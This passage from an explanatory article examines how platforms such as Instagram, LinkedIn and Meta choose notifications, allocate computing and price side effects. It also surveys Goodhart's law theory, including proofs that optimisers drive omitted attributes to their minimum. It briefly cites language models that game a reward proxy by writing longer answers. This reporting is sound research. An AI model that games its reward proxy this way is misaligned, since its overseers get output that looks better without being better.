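|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan | 30% | 96% | 95% | 1 percentage point |
| Saanvi | 8% | 36% | 30% | 6 percentage points |

A model that predicts clicks chooses Juan. Sending 1,000 notifications to people like him would produce about 300 clicks but only ten extra active users that day. Sending 1,000 to people like Saanvi would produce about 80 clicks and 60 extra active users. Measuring clicks would therefore make the first option look better, although it adds fewer active users.

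Meta found this problem in Instagram's daily digest, a push notification that lists stories a person can view. According to a 2022 engineering post by its staff, Meta had been using a click-through rate (CTR) model, which predicted whether someone would click and dropped the digest if the probability was too low. The model raised the click rate, but a large portion of the digests went to relatively active people, many of whom would have seen the same stories anyway.

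Instagram couldn't simply stop sending digests to active people, because some of them might be active as a result of the digests. Meta needed to estimate the following quantity for each user:

incremental value = P(active if the digest is sent) − P(active if the digest is dropped)

Nobody can observe what the same user would do both with and without a given digest, so Meta ran an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with 50% probability. Because the drops were random, Meta could attribute later differences in activity between similar people to the digest. It trained a neural network on the results to predict the incremental value of a digest for each user, a technique called uplift modelling.

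Marketers use uplift modelling to sort customers into four groups, which the investor Andrew Chen lists as persuadables, sure things, lost causes and sleeping dogs. Persuadables act because of the message, lost causes won't act either way, and sleeping dogs are less likely to act if they get one. Sure things would have acted anyway, and a model that predicts clicks tends to favour them.

Meta then treated sending as a budget problem, assuming that every digest used the same amount of computing and that the total available was fixed. Ideally, it would rank all the digests by incremental value and send from the top until the budget ran out. But Instagram generates digests one at a time, so it never has the full list to rank. Meta first tried sending any digest whose predicted value was above a fixed cut-off, but the predictions drifted over time, which caused the number of digests sent to drift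 too.

To fix this, Meta converted each prediction into its position among all the predictions, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If it wanted to send 40% of digests, it sent those with a position of 0.6 or above. This keeps the volume steady, but if the chosen share is too large, some digests will go out even though they make almost no difference.

Meta reported that the new system sent substantially fewer digests than the CTR model and used fewer resources, with no decline in engagement. Meta published no effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell how many digests or how much computing the system saved, or how small a decline in engagement the test could have detected. The result still supports the claim that many of the earlier digests had made little difference to engagement.

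The method has limits even if the result is right. Meta randomised individual digests, so the same person could receive one and not the next. This measures the effect of a single digest well, but it can miss how months of frequent digests affect a person's willingness to read them. The method also measures value as activity on Instagram, so a digest that interrupts someone's dinner counts as a success if it gets them to open the app.

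Focusing on incremental value can reduce the total number of messages while increasing the number some people get. According to Yan, Pinterest estimated the value of each additional message and stopped adding them when that value became too small. It sent 6–24% fewer messages, while CTR rose by 11–31% and measures of engagement on the site rose by 1–3%. Its most active users got fewer emails, with no significant fall in their activity. People who had been active on only one to three of the past 28 days got more emails, and their activity increased. Some of them may have welcomed the reminder and others may have been staying away on purpose, but activity data can't distinguish between the two groups.

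### Several teams and one person's attention

Large apps have separate teams for features such as messages, events, groups and shopping, and each team may have its own notifications. Suppose ten teams each want to send one of the ten messages for Juan. If he disables notifications, the app still loses 44 visits, but if the teams benefit equally from notifications, each loses only 4.4. A team that counts only its own loss will put the expected loss from a message at 0.0005 × 4.4 = 0.0022 visits, a tenth of the true figure. Even the tenth message brings 0.01 visits, which is more than 0.0022, so its team will send it. The ten teams can therefore send six messages too many between them, even if each accounts for disabling.

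LinkedIn's teams used to choose their notification strategies in isolation, according to Team Related's *Architecting Your Customer Notification Strategy w/ Sandor Nyako* (2021). In a post quoted in Social Media Today's *Confused or annoyed by the notifications you're getting from and on LinkedIn?*, Changji Shi of LinkedIn explained that members were dissatisfied with excessive notifications, so the company built a single platform, Air Traffic Controller, to make the final decision on every one. Other services put their requests in a queue, and the platform chooses the channel and the time, according to Apache Samza's *Air Traffic Controller with Samza at LinkedIn*.

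*Personalized Execution Time Optimization for Billion-Scale Scheduled Jobs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022; since revised) describes a Meta service that picks sending times for hundreds of uses across the company. Because the service predicts when each person is most active, different teams' notifications tended to arrive in the same hour.

The experiment used ten kinds of push notification, each sent once a day. In the control group, all ten went out in the person's peak hour. In the test group, the five high-priority notifications kept that hour and the five low-priority ones went out at other times. Engagement per notification rose by 0.13% for the high-priority notifications and 0.70% for the low-priority ones, and the app's daily users rose by 0.022%. These gains are small, although 0.022% of a very large app's users is a lot of people. The experiment shows that notifications sent together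 compete with each other, but because it changed only the timing, it doesn't show how many of the ten were worth sending.

Competition between messages also makes it hard to add up their benefits. If three campaigns reach the same person before she buys something, each campaign's report may credit the sale to that campaign. *Hierarchical Causal Uplift Modeling in Overlapping Customer Journeys* (2026) describes a check in which the company tests each campaign separately against people who get no messages from it, then compares people who get all the campaigns with people who get none. The second comparison measures the effect of the whole system, which the company can compare with the separate results.

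A company can coordinate its own teams, but it can't control the other apps on the phone. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) notes that apps competing for attention may mark all their notifications as highest priority, which makes the phone's priority settings less useful. An app that holds back takes the whole loss from doing so but shares the benefit with its competitors, whose messages then face less competition.

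### The computing cost

Large platforms send millions to billions of notifications a day, according to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026). Predicting which ones to send takes computing power, even for those that never go out. Twitter's system, for example, ranked candidates before filtering them, so it had already used computing power on the notifications it filtered out. Sending fewer notifications therefore saves only part of the computing power.

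Recommender systems do some of their computing in advance, for visits that may never happen. Meta's scheduling service also decides when to refresh the lists of posts that these systems might show each person. Predicting better times for the same number of refreshes raised engagement per refresh by about 2%, compared with a simpler rule based on each person's usual busy hours.

An engagement score doesn't include computing costs. If scoring another thousand posts slightly improves the predicted result, maximising the score means doing it, just as it means sending the tenth notification. But the company pays for the machines itself and can measure how heavily it uses them, so it has a more direct reason to put a price on computing than on interruptions.

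Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DCAF*, showed how to do this for advertisements on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Each time someone opened a page, the system scored a fixed number of candidate ads with an expensive model, whether or not the extra scoring was likely to bring in money. DCAF varies that number. For each page request, it chooses the option with the highest value of

Q − λq

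Q is the revenue the company expects from that option, q is the number of ads to score, and λ is the penalty for scoring one more ad. A search procedure raises λ when the total would exceed the computing budget and lowers it when capacity is left over.

Suppose there are two requests and enough capacity to score 400 ads (the revenue figures are invented).

| Ads scored | Expected revenue, request A | Expected revenue, request B |
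|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 16 | 3.7 |

Scoring 200 ads each for requests A and B brings in 17.5 in total. If another hundred ads are scored only when they add more than 1, the formula allocates 300 to A and 100 to B. This brings in 19 with the same amount of computing, because the third hundred ads for A add 2, while a second hundred for B would add only 0.5.

In an eleven-day live test in May 2020, DCAF scored 25% fewer ads and used 20% less of the company's graphics processors, while revenue per thousand ads shown stayed about the same (+0.24%). So a considerable part of the earlier computing had brought in almost no revenue. The authors warned that the method may treat users unequally, since requests with a lower expected value get less computing.

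More recent work has mostly used such improvements to earn more. *MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same basic formula to several stages of the ad system together at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It also added traffic forecasts, so that the weight the formula gives to computing use could be adjusted in advance. In a four-week test, MaRCA raised advertising revenue by 16.67% over fixed allocation rules with no additional computing, while DCAF raised it by 3.67%. MaRCA is designed to keep computing use close to the budget, and JD.com didn't use the improvement to run fewer machines. In offline tests, MaRCA used 95% of the capacity, compared with 92% for a version without forecasts.

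The number of ads shown also rose by 14%. The experiment measured revenue, sales and clicks, but not whether people minded the extra ads. Reducing wasted computing can therefore increase the demand on users' attention if the objective penalises the use of computing but not the use of attention.

*ROCS* (2026) follows a similar pattern with a different technique. When scoring many items for one person, it does the calculations about that person once and reuses them for every item. It then uses the saved computing for a larger model of the person and the request, which is meant to recover or improve the quality of the predictions. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* reports a 14-day test of a notification system on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The test measured computing use as well as the number of days people were active and the number of people who withdrew permission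 to send notifications.

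## When does raising a proxy lower the value it stands for?

In the ten-message example, visits kept rising after the app's net gain had begun to fall, because the count of visits didn't account for lost users. A proxy can also fail more mildly, when raising it no longer helps but does no harm. Theorists have tried to work out which conditions lead to each result.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

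David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Thomas and Uminsky summarise all four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, discusses some of them further.

*Regressional* failure comes from imperfect measurement. Suppose an app predicts open rates for 1,000 possible notifications, and every prediction is slightly off. The notification with the highest prediction is probably good, but its real open rate is probably lower than predicted. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, since engineers can adjust extreme predictions towards the average. The chosen notification is usually still better than most, so the app benefits, but by less than predicted.

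*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Among people who watch videos for five to 40 minutes a day, those who watch longer may well like the app more. A feed that maximises watch time may push some of them to five hours, where extra viewing means lost sleep. The old data include few people who watch that much, so they contain little evidence of this harm.

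*Causal* failure happens when the proxy is correlated with the value but doesn't cause it. People with many close friends on an app may enjoy it more and also open it more often. A notification can get a lonely user to open the app more often, but it doesn't give them the friends who might make it more enjoyable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model trained on a proxy for quality may learn to write longer answers that are no better.

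*Adversarial* failure happens when somebody learns what the proxy is and exploits it. For example, if comments raise a post's rank, a page can end every post with "Type YES if you agree", which will get comments but very little conversation.

These categories help diagnose a failure, but they don't show how much damage to expect. Theorists have built mathematical models to estimate the damage, but the results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

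### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that includes only some of them. In their feed example, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

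The model assumes that:

- more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same
- the attributes compete for a limited resource, such as users' attention or space on the screen
- each attribute has a lowest possible level
- the system keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can

An invented example with two attributes, engagement (E) and trust (T), shows what follows. The resource limit is E + T ≤ 6, so once the feed reaches the limit, each extra point of engagement costs a point of trust. The value to the designer is

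10 − 2^(3 − E) − 2^(3 − T)

Under this formula, each extra point of engagement adds half as much value as the one before, and each lost point of trust removes twice as much as the one before. Trust below zero means active distrust.

| Engagement | Trust | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 7 | −1 | −6.06 |

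If the feed starts at the top of the table, optimising engagement helps at first but does harm after the third row. A system that scores only engagement would continue past that point, because it can keep raising its score by reducing trust until trust reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this argument to prove their first theorem, which states that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

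The outcome depends on how low trust can fall. If it could never fall below 2, the feed would end with a value of 7.50, higher than where it started, but if it can fall to −1, the result is far worse than leaving the feed alone.

The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of value, however low, the possible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction must therefore lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the value down to that level or below. The example above meets the condition.

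Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. One is to stop the system from changing the attributes that its objective omits. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, any increase in the proxy is then a real improvement. In the two-attribute example, this would rule out every change, because engagement can grow only if trust falls. With more attributes, the system could still make useful trade-offs among those in its objective. This remedy is hard to apply in practice because engineers would have to protect attributes they have not listed and may not be able to measure.

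The other remedy is to revise the objective as the system runs. If the system might destroy a lot of trust for a tiny gain in engagement, revision can't help, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only as much as its gain requires. The designer then includes in the proxy whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use, a ratio the authors call sensitivity. After a short period, the designer checks again and either changes the proxy or stops.

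In the example, the designer would optimise engagement until both attributes reached 3 and then stop. This method guarantees improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks. Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. In each round, the system trades only the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the rest unchanged.

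Facebook's repeated changes to its reaction weights look something like the second remedy. But a platform that can't measure trust doesn't know how much trust affects users' welfare, so it can't tell when to stop. Facebook's changes also took years.

Real feeds may not be at the resource limit, either. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, for example, misinformation fell without a drop in activity. Trust also affects engagement, because people who distrust an app may leave. Optimizing engagement over a long enough period would then tend to preserve some trust, even if trust isn't part of the objective. The model excludes this effect by making the proxy depend only on the listed attributes.

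### When a few errors are very large

A proxy can also include nothing but value and error and still mislead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the formula

M = G + ξ

M is the measured score, G is the true value and ξ is the error. The question is what happens to G when a system selects only the items with the highest M.

Suppose 5,000 posts are worth 1 to users and another 5,000 are worth nothing. Each post's engagement score equals its value, except that ten posts, five of each kind, get ten extra points because they happened to start an argument. The 5,005 highest-scoring posts include all the good ones and only five worthless ones, so their average value is 0.999. But the top ten are the posts with the extra points, and their average value is 0.5, the average you would expect from picking posts at random.

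The important feature is what statisticians call the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If large errors are extremely rare, an item usually needs real value to get a very high score. If they are more common, a large error is enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They found the following results for errors that are independent of true value:

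| True value | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal distribution | True value keeps rising, though the score becomes a poorer guide |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential distribution | True value levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law (large errors fairly common) | True value rises, then falls back towards the average for all items |
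| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | The score remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Higher scores come to mean lower true value |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9 across all items, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Instagram's Explore page is far more selective, narrowing billions of items to hundreds. But the rule doesn't hold in every heavy-tailed case. In one of their examples, where value and error both follow power laws, true value begins to fall only when the system selects about the top one in four million items.

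The results also depend on errors being independent of true value, which is doubtful for feeds. An insulting post may get a high score for the same reason that it is bad for readers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, selecting ever higher scores can drive the average true value down without limit. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), formalises the law without assuming independence.

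To show how such errors might arise in a recommender system, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user who becomes addicted to what the system shows. Each piece of content is a number. The user's original preference is 0.2, and their current preference is a weighted average of that number and everything they have seen so far. After each item, the user says whether they would prefer a higher or lower number, and the system moves in that direction. The designer chooses how large the moves are.

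The designer tests different step sizes on a model of the user that underestimates addiction. The model gives the user's original preference as much weight as 50 pieces of content, when the correct figure is five. Across 100,000 randomly chosen step sizes, the designer's estimate of satisfaction correlates with actual satisfaction at 0.8. Yet the step size with the highest estimate produces an actual satisfaction of 986, while the highest available is 56,539.

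El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this shouldn't count as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice, and their formula for satisfaction supports that caution. Content that misses the user's current preference by 0.1 scores about 100, a miss of 0.01 scores about 9,000, and a perfect match scores 100,000. A few near-perfect matches can dominate the total, so the very large differences come partly from the choice of formula. The formula also measures satisfaction against the user's current preference, so a system that changed what the user wanted and then supplied it would score well. The simulation shows the danger of testing a system on a wrong model of its users, but it doesn't measure the harm of addiction itself.

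### When people keep watching after they want to stop

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) trace the mismatch between engagement and value to users' own choices. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. In their model, even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can harm them if it assumes that people always do what they want.

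The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real interests. At first, each item gives the user an average value of *v*. It also costs *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing but still cost *W*. The user can't always leave at that point, because each item has a probability *p* of making the impulsive self go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". They derive:

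expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net value is negative, the user doesn't open the app. If *q* is 0.8, *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, the user wants to watch five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

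As a platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user quits. Sessions are longest at 15 items, where the user gets no net value from the app. Raising the quality of the content would also have lengthened sessions, but it would have left users better off, so the platform can't tell the two changes apart from session length alone.

The same quality can make content both more moreish and more valuable. If *v* in the example rises with moreishness, as 3 + 0.8*p*, the user's net value is highest, at 11, when *p* is 0.5. Engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.93, where net value is again zero. Both removing all moreishness and maximising engagement would therefore be mistakes.

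Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it must be more moreish (it makes people want to keep consuming), or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

They also prove that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value per item. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* always stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for the user would produce sessions of about five items. The loss from maximising engagement is then at most about 1.3 by their formula, compared with a net value of roughly 10 under the best feed.

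Real platforms can measure more than session length. TikTok's internal document, for example, named daily active users as the company's ultimate goal. In the model, longer sessions combined with fewer visits are a sign of moreish content, so a platform that tracks both has some protection. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest testing for such content by inserting reminders to take a break. If many people leave immediately after a reminder, they probably already wanted to stop.

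But visits show whether people value an app only if people correctly predict how a session will go and stay away when it isn't worth it, which the model assumes they can do. The model also leaves out habits, which might keep people coming back to an app they regret using. Kleinberg and colleagues note that videos embedded in other sites can draw people in before the considered self has decided to visit. A push notification may do the same, and the resulting visit would then be weak evidence of whether the person values the app.

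A more basic objection is that the considered self may not always be the better judge. Someone who planned to watch for ten minutes and happily watched for an hour might say afterwards that the plan was wrong, but the model would still count much of that hour as a loss.

### When creators respond to the score

Creators also change what they make when a platform changes what it rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a game in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait or offensive language. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those the user would find worth reading, and the creator of that post receives a payoff of 1.

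In their example about retweets:

value to the user = α + quality − tricks/t

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here α is the value of a post made without effort, *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality, which is below 1. A creator who wants to reach a certain level of engagement does best to use as many tricks as the user will tolerate, and to add quality only when the user would otherwise stop reading. Posts with more tricks tend to have more quality too, because creators use quality to make up for the tricks.

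Suppose there are two creators, and every user has a tolerance of 5. A post made without effort is worth 1, and tricks take a tenth as much effort as quality. If the platform recommends posts at random, creators have no reason to make an effort, so users get a value of 1. If it ranks posts by engagement, the creators compete, and solving the game gives users an average value of only 0.08. If the platform could observe quality and rank by it, users would get 1.67.

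Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation. In the retweet example, whether it does depends mainly on the value of effortless posts and on how much users differ:

- If all users have the same tolerance, tricks cost something and effortless posts have positive value, engagement ranking always does worse. Creators add only enough quality to keep users reading, so users never get more than the value of an effortless post, and tricks reduce even that.
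- If all users have the same tolerance and effortless posts have no value or negative value, the two methods tie, because users get nothing from either.
- If users have different tolerances, engagement ranking can do better. Suppose effortless posts are worth nothing, so that random recommendation gives everyone zero. Under engagement ranking, some creators will write for the less tolerant users and must add more quality to keep them. More tolerant users who see those posts come out ahead.

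The random feed in this model is better than a truly random one because it includes only posts the user would find worth reading, so spam and abuse never appear. The result is most relevant to feeds where ordinary posts, such as friends' holiday photos, are already pleasant without much effort.

Immorlica and colleagues also found that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read. If tricks in the example above took no effort, both creators would use them up to the limit, and could then compete only by adding quality that allowed still more tricks. The average quality that users see would be 0.67, compared with 0.14 when tricks take a tenth as much effort as quality. They suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by being more open about their metrics, since this would make gaming easier. But in this example, the extra tricks would cancel out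 the higher quality, and the average value to users would fall from 0.08 to zero.

Ranking content to maximise engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators adapt. Immorlica and colleagues show this when tricks that raise engagement take creators no effort and users have many different levels of tolerance for them.

They tested one prediction on Twitter data in which 1,730 people had answered questions about tweets in their feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, the correlation in the chronological feed was close to zero and not statistically significant.

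This is weak support for the model. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets attract more likes, whatever their quality. The correlation also doesn't show whether users would be better off with random recommendations.

The assumption that users can judge a post before reading it fits clickbait poorly, since clickbait misleads them about what they will get. Real platforms also can't reliably filter out every post that a user would regret reading. Without such a filter, creators could use more tricks and add no quality.

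### When a large gain in value costs little engagement

A platform can sometimes serve users better without giving up much engagement. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that shows two items on each visit, chosen from popular and niche content. The user picks whichever item they like better, or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately, with an average value of 1. Most people dislike niche items, valuing them at −1, but a small share, *s*, love them and value them at (1 − *s*)/*s*.

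If *s* is small enough, always showing two popular items maximises engagement. It also means that the platform never finds out who would have loved the niche. Besbes and colleagues propose a method called PEAR (posterior-based exploration-driven adaptive recommendations) to correct this:

1. Show one popular item and one niche item.
2. After each visit, use the person's choice to update the estimated probability that they love the niche.
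3. Keep showing one of each while this probability is at least *s*, its starting value.
4. If it falls below *s*, show two popular items from then on.

When niche fans are very rare in the model, they are also so enthusiastic that they almost always choose the niche item. One refusal is therefore enough to show that a user isn't a fan. Other users choose the niche item by chance only about 9% of the time, so most of them see just one niche item before PEAR returns to popular items.

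The loss from this experiment depends on the weight the platform gives to later visits, which the table shows as the discount factor. At 0, only the current visit counts, and at 0.99, the next visit counts 99% as much as the current one. The changes are relative to always showing popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
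|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that plans far ahead would therefore give up almost no engagement for a large increase in value. It can infer which kind of content people prefer from their choices, so it doesn't need to measure value directly. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a simpler method that starts without information on how much people like either kind of content. There, engagement and value conflicted only when few enough users liked the niche content.

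The large gain depends on the value the model assigns to niche content. If one user in 100 loves it, that user values it at 99, and if one in 1,000 loves it, that user values it at 999. However rare the fans are, their enjoyment adds about 1 to the average for all users, which accounts for the whole gain. For most users, average value falls from 1.86 to 1.41 on the visit where they see the niche item. If 1% of users were fans but valued the niche at only 5, showing it to them would raise average value by less than 2%, even after the platform had identified them all.

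Users in this model also always choose what is best for them, so they never keep watching after they want to stop. We therefore can't conclude from the result that reducing moreish content would involve an equally small loss. The result applies to value that people miss because the platform never shows them something they would love.

Showing two items at once also limits the responses lost by testing a niche item, because a person who dislikes it can still choose the popular one. A push notification usually has room for only one item. With the same preferences, replacing a single popular item with a niche one would cut a typical person's chance of responding from 73% to 27%. In the model, people also come back after a poor recommendation, whereas someone who gets an unwanted notification may disable notifications before the app has enough data to estimate their preferences.

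## How are side effects given a price in the objective?

A company that doesn't want its notifications to drive people away has to include that risk in the system's objective, because an optimiser doesn't account for anything the objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns that such a system may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain in its task.

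Suppose an app scores notifications only by the chance of a click. It can send Juan one with a 10.0% chance of a click and a 0.05% chance of making him disable notifications, or another where the chances are 10.1% and 0.5%. The app sends the second, accepting ten times the risk that he disables notifications to raise the chance of a click by a tenth of a percentage point. If it instead counted a click as one visit and subtracted 44 visits for each expected disabling, as in the earlier example, the scores would be 0.078 and −0.119, and it would send the first.

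Designers have several ways to count such costs:

- A hard cap limits how many messages one person can get, such as five a day.
- A negative weight subtracts points in proportion to the predicted chance of something unwanted. X's feed does this with reports and blocks.
- A constraint on a total, such as all the messages a platform sends in a day, leaves the system to work out who should get them.
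- A model of long-term value predicts how a message will change what the person does later, so that the cost appears as lost future activity.

A cap is easy to understand, but it puts no penalty on messages below the limit. Suppose Juan has three possible notifications on a quiet day, worth 0.03, 0.01 and 0.005 visits. The next day, during a big news story, he has five, worth 0.09, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. With a cap of three a day, the system sends six messages over the two days and brings 0.275 visits. With a penalty of 0.02 visits per message instead, it also sends six, one on the quiet day and five on the busy one, and brings 0.35 visits.

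How well a price works depends on how accurate the predictions are. If a fault made every prediction five times too high, the system with the price would send all eight messages, but the cap would still limit messages to three a day. This is a good reason to use both. Twitter kept a daily maximum in its 2022 experiment, and Douyin's system has fixed waiting periods, measured in minutes, after each notification and each time the person uses the app.

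### How LinkedIn's limits become prices

*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* shows how a limit on a total turns into a price on each message. LinkedIn has many notifications it could send. For notification *i*, ΔFᵢ is the increase in the probability that the person visits within some period, such as 24 hours, and Pᵢ is the probability of a click. The variable yᵢ is 1 if LinkedIn sends the notification and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

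maximise Σ ΔFᵢyᵢ

subject to Σ Pᵢyᵢ ≥ minimum clicks

and Σ yᵢ ≤ maximum sends

The minimum number of clicks is there to keep the notifications relevant, and the maximum number of sends is there to prevent overload.

The standard method is to replace each limit with a price. Let κ₁ be a bonus for each expected click and κ₂ a charge for each message. The objective becomes

Σ ΔFᵢyᵢ + κ₁(Σ Pᵢyᵢ − minimum clicks) − κ₂(Σ yᵢ − maximum sends)

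Collecting everything that depends on yᵢ gives

Σ (ΔFᵢ + κ₁Pᵢ − κ₂)yᵢ

The two limits no longer tie the notifications together, so LinkedIn can decide on each one separately. Sending notification *i* raises the total only if its bracket is positive, which gives the rule:

send if ΔFᵢ + κ₁Pᵢ > κ₂

The prices must be set so that both limits hold. κ₂ is too low if the rule sends too many messages, and κ₁ is too low if it brings too few clicks. A limit that would hold even without a price gets a price of zero. In the paper, yᵢ can take values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear programme, so suitable prices exist whenever both limits can be met together.

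In this invented example, each row stands for 1,000 similar notifications. LinkedIn may send 2,000 in total and wants at least 350 clicks.

| Group | Added visits per message | Chance of a click | Score with κ₁ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 5% | 0.065 |
| B | 0.05 | 10% | 0.060 |
| C | 0.04 | 30% | 0.070 |
| D | 0.02 | 35% | 0.055 |
| E | 0.01 | 15% | 0.025 |

Without the minimum for clicks, LinkedIn would send groups A and B, which bring 110 extra visits but only 150 clicks. With the minimum, the best choice is A and C, which bring 100 extra visits and 350 clicks. A threshold of κ₂ = 0.062 selects exactly these two groups.

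In a large pool, κ₂ is roughly the number of visits LinkedIn would gain by raising the maximum by one message. A manager who sets a maximum therefore also sets a penalty for each message, perhaps without knowing what it is. The penalty is the same for everybody, so interrupting someone who hates notifications counts no more than interrupting someone who likes them.

The estimate of ΔF also helps to space messages out. The paper models the time until each person's next visit using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can handle incomplete records. Records are often incomplete here because another notification arrives before the person has visited. In LinkedIn's data, the longer people had gone without visiting after a notification, the less likely they were to visit in the next few hours. The model assumes that each new notification resets this elapsed time to zero.

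Suppose sending Saanvi a notification now gives her a 39% chance of visiting in the next four hours. If LinkedIn had just sent her another, her chance without the new one might be 33%, so the new one would add only six percentage points. If the last notification was twelve hours ago, her chance without a new one might be 10%, so sending it would add 29 points. The threshold would then hold back the early message without a separate penalty for frequency.

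LinkedIn's live test in this paper used a different rule for notifications that could wait, such as birthdays. That rule divides ΔF by the chance that the person will visit anyway, so a frequent visitor needs a larger gain to qualify. Over one week, it produced 1.86% more sessions than sending everything immediately, and CTR rose by 2.51%. The published measures don't include the number of notifications sent or disabled. The test is good evidence for better timing, but it doesn't show how well the limits and prices worked.

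### Instagram's penalty for repetition

Instagram's 2025 framework penalises notifications that resemble recent ones. Meta gives the score as:

Score = R × D

D = (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)…

R is the score from the existing engagement models. Each *p* covers one kind of similarity, such as having the same author or coming from the same part of the app. In the basic version, *p* is 1 if the candidate is too similar to any recently sent notification and 0 otherwise. Each *w*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty.

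Suppose Instagram wants to tell Juan about another story from Saanvi, and R is 0.30. It has recently sent him a notification about her and one about a story. With a penalty of 0.4 for the repeated author and 0.2 for the repeated part of the app, the score is:

0.30 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.144

A reel from another friend, with an R of 0.20 and no penalties, now ranks higher. If the notification for Saanvi's story repeated only the part of the app, the story would score 0.24 and still rank above the reel. With both penalties and an R of 0.45, it would score 0.216 and also rank above the reel. So Instagram can still send a repeated notification if it expects a strong enough response.

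The highest-scoring notification must also meet a quality threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, Instagram would not notify Juan about Saanvi's story even if it had nothing else to send him. The penalty can therefore reduce the number of messages as well as change which ones Instagram sends.

The basic penalty is the same for the tenth notification about Saanvi as for the second, because *p* indicates only whether a similar one exists. Meta plans to make penalties grow as a person receives more notifications or receives them closer together, which would bring the formula closer to penalizing interruption.

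Meta says the framework significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and improved CTR, but gives no effect sizes and no figures for visits or for people disabling notifications. CTR would probably rise if Instagram simply dropped the notifications people were least likely to click, so the claimed results don't show how much the variety helped.

### Predicting the later cost of a message

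Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximize total reward over time, which suits notifications because many of their side effects appear later. Twitter and LinkedIn described such systems in 2022, but they accounted for side effects differently.

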